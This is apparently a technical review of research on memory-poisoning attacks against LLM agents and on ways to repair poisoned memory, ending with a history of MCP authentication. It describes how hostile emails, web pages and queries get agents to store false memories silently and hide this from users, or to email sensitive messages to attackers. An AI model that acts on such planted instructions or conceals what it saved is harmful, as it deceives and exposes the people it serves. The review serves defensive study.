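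*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share a memory. Suppose hospital staff share an agent that looks up patient records. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent, through plausible intermediate steps, to link one patient with another patient's data. The attacker gradually shortens the hints in these questions until the agent saves records that look harmless. When a colleague later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records and may return the wrong person's data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports average success rates for MINJA of 98.2% for storing the records and 76.8% for the whole attack. A personal agent with one user isn't exposed to this attack, because the attacker would have to be that user.

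An outsider can still reach a personal agent through the material it reads. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a method called eTAMP to attack web agents through the pages the agents visit. According to Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*, the agents kept raw records of their past tasks, and the tests covered six models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, on the simulated websites of WebArena and VisualWebArena. A page's text can enter that kind of memory without the model taking any step to save it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who can publish hostile text but cannot query the agent or see its output.

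*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack that plants a false memory with a single email. The attacker builds an imitation of a personal agent and uses it to train a small language model to write hostile emails. An email scores well if the imitation saves the false memory, preferably in a file it always loads, and doesn't reveal this in its reply to the user. The trained model can then write an email to plant a new false memory without testing it on the victim first.

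The researchers put each email in a real mail system among harmless messages. In the foreground tests the user asked the agent to check the mail, and in the background tests a scheduler started the job. In a new session, the user asked a question that the false memory was relevant to. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and gave a later answer that the memory had changed. The table gives the results for 56 cases. The two Sonnet models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

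| Model | Complete success, background | Complete success, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

Cruder emails that just asked the agent to silently save something never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Foreground attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 did badly only because the model tended to write its reasoning into its replies. It had still saved the false memory in 98% of those cases.

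Zhang and colleagues also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. Complete success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases. The request therefore protects only users who read the report and remove the entry.

Several design choices make these rates higher than an attacker should expect in practice. The researchers started with 200 cases and kept the 108 in which a memory placed directly in the store had already changed GPT-5.4's behaviour, so the results cover only falsehoods known to work once stored. Every run also began with a clean workspace, and the inbox had no spam filter.

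### How outside text becomes a memory

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Huawei Canada, presented their study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They describe four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something.
- The system prompt contains a standing rule, such as to save important information, and the model decides what qualifies.
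- The harness has the model condense a long or finished session into a summary, a step called compaction.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

They then identify nine weaknesses that let an outsider exploit these channels, and conclude that the features that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison. The table's last column applies that idea to each weakness.

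| Weakness | Where it lies | What the design gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data look alike | Model | Nothing, but nobody knows how to remove it |
| The model loses track of which source supplied what | Model | Nothing, but nobody knows how to remove it |
| The rule on what to save is vague | Prompt | The agent keeps useful facts that nobody listed in advance |
| Summaries ignore where information came from | Prompt | Little beyond a simpler prompt |
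| Nothing checks an entry before the harness saves it | System | The agent learns without interrupting the user |
| All sources share one context | System | The agent can easily combine an email with other records |
| Long outside text can trigger a summary | System | Long tasks can continue when the context fills up |
| Nothing checks a new skill | System | The agent learns procedures by itself |
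| The agent keeps revising its own skills | System | Skills can improve with use |

Most of the weaknesses outside the model therefore come from choices made for convenience. The way summaries treat all sources alike looks more like an oversight, and a vendor could reduce this problem without giving up much.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, using GPT-OSS-120B for both. In the table, "Used" is the share of saved memories that influenced a related task in a later session.

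| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that fits the rule on what to save | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
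| Bad step in a task that becomes a skill | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results puts the whole attack's success rate at about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, and loads its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but a comparison of two products can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The tests also simplified delivery for email, Slack and web tasks by including the hostile text with the user's request, in a block labelled as untrusted, so the agent didn't have to fetch it.

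Filters designed for prompt injection helped only partly. The best of four, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. *MemPoison* (2026) adds that a filter that checks entries as they are saved can't catch those that become harmful only in combination or in a later context.

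A stricter rule on what to save may do more to keep false facts out of an agent's memory. OpenClaw saved only 8% of the false facts, while Hermes saved 65%, even though both ran the same model.

### Memories that wait for the right question

Das and colleagues study an attack called Trojan Hippo, which plants an instruction that takes effect only when the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The agent then emails the user's message to the attacker. The researchers built a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory: a list of saved facts, facts that a second model extracts using a product called Mem0, a vector search over past conversations, and the recent conversation history. The assistant read one hostile email, went through up to 100 harmless sessions and then received a question about a sensitive subject.

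After 100 sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. Emails tuned for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs with vector search, 35% with conversation history, 5% with the saved list and none with Mem0. The success rate didn't fall steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew.

These rates apply to an attacker who knows the assistant's prompt, tools and type of memory and can test many emails on a copy. The test sets were small, with four cases for each subject and type of memory. Changing only the order of the harmless sessions had a large effect. With conversation history, 14 of 20 reordered runs reached 100%, and the other six were much lower.

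Das and colleagues tested four defences, and the strictest one stopped every attack. It labels anything the assistant saves after reading the inbox as tainted, and it blocks outgoing email in any session where the assistant has read the inbox or retrieved a tainted memory. The assistant therefore can't read a message and answer it without a person stepping in. Saving only the user's own messages was less disruptive. With Gemini and vector search, this defence cut the attack success rate from 85% to 5%, while average task success fell from 99% to 89%. Most of that drop came from one kind of task, because the assistant could no longer remember its own earlier suggestions.

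The effect of a planted memory depends on what the user asks next. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the saving, retrieval and use of planted memories on six models. The researchers hid attacks in 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. Some false memories concerned preferences and beliefs, and others actions, such as where to upload files.

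When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of the false memories about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. In later sessions, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory about an action was in the context of a related task, it changed the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of cases.

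An attack can have a high success rate at one step and still rarely work overall. Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false memories about actions that reached it in a related task, but it saved so few that the whole attack would work only about 4% of the time. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues put the whole attack's success rate on related requests at 41% to 74% for false memories about preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for those about actions. On unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. A false memory about a supplier would therefore do most of its damage when the agent next handles an invoice from that supplier.

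### Tests with a fuller memory

An agent in daily use has many legitimate memories, which compete with a false one for retrieval. To examine this, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on a hospital-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

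The two models resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records usually took the places that the poisoned ones would have filled. With Llama, the poisoned records were nearly always included, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

This is a large drop from a small change, but the experiment covered only one pair of patients, one question and two old models. The agent also searched its memory by similarity of spelling, which favours records that mention the same patient number. Searching by meaning might give a different result.

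In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and five memory systems. They linked AgentDojo's office tasks into 155 sequences of sessions and placed one hostile passage in a tool result, usually in the first session. In the hardest setting for the attacker, the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: similar jobs, no earlier history | Later tasks affected: mixed jobs, about 50 earlier sessions | Runs affected at least once: mixed jobs, about 50 earlier sessions |
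|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The first column shows results for attacks tuned to each memory system. Part of the drop in the second column comes from mixing different kinds of work, since an instruction about banking seldom matters to a travel booking. The earlier history also had a large effect of its own. In the mixed jobs, Letta retrieved the poison for 56% of later tasks without the history and 8% with it.

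The last column matters more to a firm whose agent makes payments, because a single successful attack could send the payment to account B. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 5.3% of tasks, but nearly half of the runs included at least one such task.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Trojan Hippo's success after 100 harmless sessions can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' low rates, because the two studies count different things. Das and colleagues scored only the session in which the user raised the subject that the attack was designed for. Yang and colleagues scored every later task, including many to which the attack was irrelevant. They also put the harmless history before the poison, whereas Das and colleagues' 100 sessions came after it.

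Results can differ widely even for the same product. Zhang and colleagues report 87.5% complete success against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, while in Dash and colleagues' benchmark the two steps together succeed about 5% of the time. The studies used different models, and only Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker for the task and removed cases that wouldn't have worked once stored. The memories may also have been stored in different places. MemGhost's training rewarded emails that got the falsehood into files OpenClaw loads in every session, while Dash and colleagues attribute their low rate of use to the fact that OpenClaw has to search for its memories.

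The harness can change the result for a single model, too. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude or Gemini. A reported rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness, memory and attacker. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. They show that always loading memories, saving them freely and starting with an empty store each tend to help the attacker.

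### Poison that copies itself

Some planted memories produce new ones. *Zombie Agents* (2026) studies injections that reinforce themselves in agents that learn from their own experience. A malicious web page gets the agent to store an instruction that changes its behaviour whenever the agent retrieves it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that, against agents that search their memory, the attack depends on storing the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

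Dash and colleagues warn that an agent such as Hermes treats each error-free run of a poisoned skill as evidence that the skill works, and so might build later revisions around the bad step. The concern is reasonable, but their benchmark did not test it. It measured only whether the agent saved the skill and used it afterwards.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that the poison spreads, because they tracked which entries contained it after each session. An agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of what it did, and that record can also contain the planted instruction. In the tests on similar jobs, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries retrieved at least one that the agent had written or rewritten after the original attack. With tuned attacks, the range was 37% to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make a malicious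 instruction look like established practice.

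## Experiments on cleaning a poisoned memory

Suppose the firm finds out in July that its agent has paid two invoices into a fraudster's account. The firm wants to recover the money, and it also needs a selective repair, which removes the false note about account B and everything derived from that note but keeps the rest of what the agent has learned.

It is harder to show that a repair works than to show that an attack does. One successful route proves that an attack works, as Chen, Feng and colleagues point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), but a repair has to cover every place the bad content could return from. They surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived memories, or on whether a repaired agent stays clean once it starts learning again.

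### Starting again or going back

Deleting the whole memory is the surest remedy because nobody has to work out which entries are bad. The wipe must cover backups, search indexes, stores shared with other agents and any running sessions. In the experiments of *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting only the stored record changed nothing because the content remained in the running agent's summary, plan and cache. A complete wipe also erases everything the agent had learned about the firm.

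Restoring a snapshot loses less. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the agent's entire memory after every change and lets an operator restore any earlier copy by its number. If the supplier's email arrived on 3 June, the copy from 2 June contains neither the false note nor anything derived from it. But restoring that copy also erases every legitimate memory saved since then, perhaps including another supplier's genuine change of address. ChronoMem discards the later versions after a restore, so an operator who goes back too far can't undo the mistake.

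The operator also has to know when the poison arrived, which may be long before anyone notices a problem. The instructions that Das and colleagues planted still worked after 100 harmless sessions. ChronoMem accepts requests in ordinary language, such as to undo an update about a particular subject, but it often selects the wrong version. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, it chose the right version 20.5% of the time and had it among its top five candidates 38.9% of the time.

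Restoring an earlier version still worked better than the alternatives. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct answer after a restore, 28.9% when the old memories were searched for relevant passages, and 2.3% when the model was only told to ignore later information. Su and colleagues ran these tests on ordinary conversations that contained no poison.

### Asking the agent to clean up

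An operator could also ask the agent to repair its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEMSECBENCH* with 310 cases from programming and science, daily life and office work. One of their examples closely resembles the supplier's invoice. A PDF for setting up a new supplier gives temporary payment details valid until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

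In each case, the agent starts with a clean memory and does an ordinary job that exposes it to hostile content. If the content persists in memory, the researchers continue with two separate copies of the poisoned store. They give the agent a normal task with the first copy to test whether the poison causes the intended harm. With the second, they give it a neutral clean-up request that doesn't identify the poison and is worded the same way in every case. The researchers judge the repair by what is left in the store, not by what the agent says it deleted.

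Every case ran on 24 configurations, combining two harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. On average, the hostile content persisted in 84.2% of cases and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. When stored poison did no harm, this was usually because the agent retrieved it but didn't act on it.

In cases where the poison had persisted, the agents removed it 86.3% of the time. They kept every legitimate memory the case required only 62.5% of the time, and did both in 56.1% of cases. Repairs failed far more often because agents lost good memories than because they left poison behind. In about 30% of cases the agent removed the poison but damaged something legitimate, while in about 6% it kept the good memories but left the poison. The standard is strict, since one lost memory fails the whole case, but an operator who counts only deleted poison would greatly overestimate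 how well these agents repair memory.

The results behind the averages differ greatly. The table gives the share of poisoned cases in which each configuration achieved selective repair. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also links the names and topics in its entries.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
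|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's own memory | 46% | 70% | 88% | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Mem0-Graph | 39% | 56% | 87% | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% | 21% | 49% | 24% |

A-MEM had the best results with OpenClaw and some of the worst with Hermes, using the same three models. Averaged over all its configurations, OpenClaw repaired about 70% of cases and Hermes about 42%. A buyer therefore can't tell how well an agent will recover just by knowing which memory system or which model it uses. An agent's resistance to attack doesn't predict its recovery either. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM barely changed the share of successful attacks (59.0% against 56.5%), but selective repair rose from 46.3% to 87.6%.

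Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models tested, also judged most of the results. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 verdicts. An operator who already knows which entry is false has an easier job than these agents did.

Even a specific request may have no effect. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), most requests to forget something never reach the memory store. A simple vector store has no way to delete, so it saves the request as one more memory. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. Some other systems delete more than the user asked for, or start refusing to answer questions in general.

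Automatic repair can damage good memories too. The method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) weakens suspicious memories and then gradually restores the harmless ones. With the restoring step at its best setting, a hospital-records agent answered 85.0% of questions correctly. Without that step, it answered 67.4% correctly, and attacks were no less successful.

### A score that penalises both kinds of failure

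PurgeBench, a benchmark described by Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, combines removal and preservation in one number. It plants 30 hostile entries in a memory store, applies a cleaning procedure and measures three things on a scale from 0 to 1. Eradication (ER) is how much of the poison the procedure removed, utility retained (UR) is how useful the memory still is, and resistance to re-emergence (RR) is how well the poison stays away. The score, called Recovery-Completeness, is

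RC = harmonic mean(ER, UR) × RR

The harmonic mean of two numbers is low if either of them is low. Take an invented procedure with ER = 0.8, UR = 0.9 and RR = 0.75:

harmonic mean = (2 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85

RC ≈ 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64

Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the store scores zero because nothing useful remains.

The best of the seven methods that Munirathinam tested also happened to score 0.64. It deleted every entry from an untrusted source, which was possible because memorywire, a proposed common format for agent memories, has a field for each entry's source. This removed four of the five classes of poison, including dormant entries and poisoned procedures. Detectors from the security organisation OWASP scored 0.036. They check for leaked secrets and the typical wording of injections, so they miss plausible false statements.

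The remaining class consisted of hostile instructions inside genuine memories from trusted sources. No automatic procedure removed these without destroying the good memory as well. Suppose a note reads "This supplier invoices quarterly, and payments go to account B", and only the first half is true. Deleting the note removes the poison but also loses the true half. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to examine, which is sensible if there are only a few.

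One person designed the format, the tool and the benchmark, and 30 entries are too few to predict success rates in real memory stores. Deletion by source also needs accurate source labels. It could harm the firm more than the score indicates, because much of its agent's information about suppliers comes from the suppliers' own emails. A rule that treats every outside email as untrusted would delete most of that information along with the poisoned entries.

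### Withdrawn entries that stay in force

When somebody corrects a fact, many memory systems mark the old entry as invalid but keep it, so that an auditor can later see what the agent believed at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the entry, using five systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) in nine scenarios with nine models. Each scenario had a withdrawn policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. In one, the withdrawn policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000.

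The withdrawn policy could stay in force in three ways:

- **The system never records the withdrawal.** When the researchers supplied ordinary text contradicting the old policy, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and marked neither as withdrawn, in all nine scenarios.
- **The system hides the withdrawal.** Zep recorded it in six of the nine scenarios but didn't pass the mark on to the application, which therefore couldn't filter out the old policy.
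- **The system ignores the withdrawal when it searches.** Graphiti returned the old policy along with its mark, and so did mem0 when the researchers switched off a filter that is normally on.

To measure the consequences, the researchers wrote correctly marked entries directly into the stores. Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. The agents took the prohibited action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text it received showed which policy was outdated. When software removed the marked entries before the model saw them, the rate fell to zero.

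The 43.1% figure applies to two configurations, one of which isn't the product's default. In the same tests, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy, and mem0's normal filter withheld it. The entries were outdated company rules rather than false information written by an attacker. But an operator who corrects the note about account B depends on the same mechanisms, and may believe the note is gone while the agent still reads it.

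Shen and colleagues built a guard that an application can add without changing the memory system. It withholds marked entries and the older of any two entries that contradict each other. With unmarked entries in mem0, it eliminated unsafe actions, but in Zep it caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn entries, and in cognee and Graphiti it did slightly worse than no defence. An early version treated the order of search results as a clue to age, so in one store it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

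The results of *MemPoison* look much more encouraging. Removing the known poison from what an agent retrieved corrected 95.7% of the corrupted answers when the poison was in a single entry, 88.9% when it was spread over several entries, and 92.2% when it took effect only after a trigger.

Both sets of results can be true because the *MemPoison* researchers knew which entries to remove, deleted all the fragments together and kept them out of the model's input. In the revocation tests, the bad entry was also known, but the model could still read it. An operator can therefore expect deletion to work once somebody has found all the poison and the software keeps it out of the model's input. The agents in Chen and colleagues' benchmark had to find the poison first, which helps explain why they did worse.

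Deleted text can also survive inside the product. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane found in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the old text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. An agent may never search that table, but somebody who later rebuilds the memory from the database could restore the poisoned text.

### How far one bad entry reaches

Deleting the original text still leaves the problem of finding the memories an agent derived from it. Ameur and colleagues faced this problem in their main experiments, which concerned people who want an agent to forget a secret rather than victims of poisoning. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and let a model write the agent's memory. They then deleted the 71 messages in the ordinary way. Someone holding all the files could still recover 70 of the secrets, and the model had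 copied 60 of them word for word into derived memories.

The solution uses a cautious rule that counts all the text in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. The harness can record this without knowing how the model works. The rule covers every stored memory that the secret could have influenced, but it also covers memories that the secret didn't influence and was only in context for. Information flow control has the same problem, because its labels end up on everything.

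The damage can be estimated with a short formula. If a memory has f conversation turns behind it, and the user forgets a random fraction p of all turns, the chance of losing that memory is about

1 − (1 − p)^f

If 1% of turns are forgotten (p = 1%), a memory based on four turns has about a 4% chance of being lost, and one based on 100 turns has a 63% chance. The experiment's results were close to these predictions. In one design, the model read earlier summaries while summarising whole sessions, so each memory was based on an average of 181.5 turns. Forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. In the other design, the model wrote facts from four turns at a time and never read earlier memories. Each memory was based on an average of 3.8 turns, and forgetting 1% of the turns erased 3.8% of the derived memories.

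The firm has one bad email to remove, so its case is closer to forgetting a single turn than a random 1% of turns. In a smaller run that also used session summaries, forgetting one turn erased on average 58 of the roughly 190 derived memories per conversation.

Using short windows didn't make the agent's answers worse. With a small model, the answers improved because the model had less text to condense and lost fewer details. But an agent that looks at only four turns at a time can't learn a lesson that connects events from different months, which is one reason people want summaries.

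Ameur and colleagues tried a looser rule, which would delete less, by counting only the three most similar pieces of text as sources. With session summaries, this left readable traces of 13 of the 71 secrets. An operator removing poison has to make the same choice between deleting too much and leaving some of the poison behind.

Much of the loss is recoverable if the original conversations still exist. In the design with session summaries, forgetting 1% of the turns under the cautious rule cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. After the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving turns, the score rose to 27.9.

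Tracing copies doesn't catch everything, because a model can work out a deleted fact from other evidence. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 secrets that left hints elsewhere in the memory. After a model chose ten more turns to delete, a reader could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets. A false belief supported by several planted hints might return in the same way, though the benchmark didn't test poison.

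### Repair with a record of origins

Existing memory systems do little to update derived memories when their source is corrected. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or changed source entries in six systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Graphiti. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, depending on the system and the kind of change.

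Their own method first takes every affected item out of use, then tries to rebuild each one from material that is still valid. It left none of the bad items available, but this follows from the design, because the researchers assumed a complete record of which items influenced which, and the method withdraws every item that record shows as affected. The recovery rates are more useful. After a deletion, the method restored 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. When the researchers supplied a correct replacement for the bad source, the rates rose to 45.1% and 33.1%. So an operator who can tell the agent the supplier's true account number should recover more than one who only deletes the false one.

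Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to avoid withdrawing so much in the first place. Their dependency-guided rollback starts from a false entry that somebody has already identified. It works through a record of which memories the agent read, what it concluded from them, which tools it called and what it saved:

1. It traces everything that depends on the false entry.
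2. It keeps any item that also has support from an unaffected source. A rule about checking tax numbers might survive, for example, if the agent had based it on the accountant's manual as well as the fraudulent email.
3. It deletes the false entry and sets aside derived memories that still contain a detail found only there, such as the account number.
4. It reruns the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer.

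In 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, dependency-guided rollback corrected 85.3% of the failed answers. The next best method, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. Dependency-guided rollback also kept every harmless memory and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But the error later recurred in 26.6% of its cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-led repair, which redid more of the work. Its check for independent support may also keep memories that are only partly supported. For example, it keeps a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if one sound source supports only the destination.

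For a firm that makes payments, preventing a recurrence matters more than saving model calls. The firm would probably do better to redo more of the work or have a person check every surviving memory that mentions the supplier.

Both methods need a good record of dependencies. *MemTX* (2026), which proposes a similar kind of repair, states that an unrecorded derivation never gets repaired.

Sometimes a firm can avoid the problem by storing less. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compares repairing derived memories with rereading the original records whenever the agent needs them. Repairing the memories after a change used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding them. But over the system's whole life, maintaining and repairing them took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the records. An agent that looks up the account number in the firm's accounts before every payment doesn't need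 to remember it, and a false note about it would do less harm.

### Payments that have already gone out

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse actions it has already taken elsewhere, such as making a payment. Su et al. and Wang et al. both exclude these outside effects from what their systems can undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes what a fuller rollback would require. The harness would save checkpoints of the agent's state and list every outside action taken since the last checkpoint. Each tool would also need a compensating action, such as cancelling an order it had placed.

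Some actions have no compensating action, or have one only for a while. A bank may be able to stop a payment before it settles but not after. *MemTX* can't represent that change because it labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance. It can only log an irreversible action as a leaked effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent goes into use, controlling them more strictly, and testing the recovery procedure in advance. The firm would probably benefit more from holding any payment to a new account for a day than from a better way to clean the memory afterwards.

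### Adding repair to a store that is already full

Few researchers have built any of this. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that they concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. They call rollback the rarest capability. The collection is only a selection of the literature and is not direct evidence about commercial products.

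Most agents already in use have built up memories without recording where each entry came from. The methods differ in how well they can still clean a memory like this.

| Method | Can a vendor add it now? | Limits for memories saved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the store | Yes | Loses all legitimate memories |
| Snapshots | Yes, from today | No clean version exists unless somebody kept a backup from before the attack |
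| Source labels | Yes, for new entries | Old entries have no label |
| Dependency-guided rollback | Yes, for new entries | Can't follow links that the harness never recorded |
| Filter for withdrawn entries | Yes, if the memory system passes on its marks | Works only on entries that somebody has marked |
| Guard against contradictions | Yes | Misses poison that contradicts nothing, and withholds some correct entries |
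| Clean-up by the agent | Yes, if the agent can edit its memory | Often damages legitimate memories |
| Rebuilding from old conversations | Yes, if the conversations still exist | Somebody must identify the hostile material and leave it out |

Even deletion can be awkward to add from outside the memory system. Munirathinam found that cognee's public command for adding a memory doesn't return the identifier that its deletion command needs, so another program can't delete a specific entry.

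Starting a record of where each memory came from doesn't take much code. Ameur and colleagues connected theirs to mem0 with about 140 lines. But the record covers only what the agent writes after it begins, and Wang and colleagues didn't attempt to infer missing links from ordinary text logs. Each month without a record adds to the security debt by leaving more memories that nobody can trace.

Rebuilding an old store looks like the best compromise between wiping it and repairing it selectively. The firm would feed its saved emails and conversations through the memory system again, leave out the fraudulent email, and record the source of each new entry. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, a small model on an ordinary processor rewrote the summaries of 26 sessions in 14 minutes. Processing a year of office work would take much longer, and none of these experiments involved rebuilding a large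 poisoned store this way.

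## The Model Context Protocol: authentication added after adoption

A standard is harder to fix than one vendor's agent, because thousands of developers write software that follows it and nobody can update all of that software at once. MCP had no rules for authentication when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Its maintainers have since added them in dated versions of the specification, so the changes are unusually easy to trace.

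### How a client, a server and a tool interact

In the payment example, the firm's accounts system could offer its data through an MCP server, a program that describes a set of tools and runs them on request. The MCP client, the part of the harness that communicates with the server, first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. When the model later calls the tool for looking up the supplier, the client passes the call to the server, which returns the record.

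A local server runs on the user's computer, where the client starts it and exchanges text with it directly. Nobody on the internet can reach it, so making the client log in would add little. A remote server has a web address, and anyone who finds the address can send it requests. If its tools aren't meant for everyone, it needs authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what they may do.

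### Five specifications in twenty months

According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), authentication and authorisation were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" at launch. The maintainers were considering ways to add them, and in the meantime clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

Leaving out authentication made sense for local servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, explains that the protocol's designers expected a single application to talk to a server on the same computer. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024) recommended that clients support such local connections whenever possible. But the first release also included a way to connect over the network, so from the start developers could build remote servers but had no standard way to protect them.

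In March 2025, four months after launch, the maintainers added a framework that uses OAuth 2.1. OAuth is the system behind the web pages where you choose whether to let an app use your calendar. The app sends the user to a login service, the user approves, and the service sends a one-time code to the app's return address. The app exchanges the code for an access token, which it includes in every request.

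OAuth normally requires a developer to register an app and its return address with the login service in advance. The March specification of MCP instead recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself automatically, because clients can't know all possible servers in advance and manual registration would create friction for users (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification made the entire authorization framework optional.

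The June 2025 version separated the login service from the MCP server. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, explained that servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, and that the new rules suited existing OAuth systems better. Clients also had to name the server for which they wanted a token, a rule meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

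Dynamic registration was one of developers' main complaints. Many login services don't let strangers register apps, so developers had to build an intermediary program, which Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) calls complex, slow and error-prone work. The November 2025 version introduced a replacement in which a client identifies itself with a web address where the login service can read a description of the client. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated dynamic registration and added several checks on logins. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still lists authorisation as optional.

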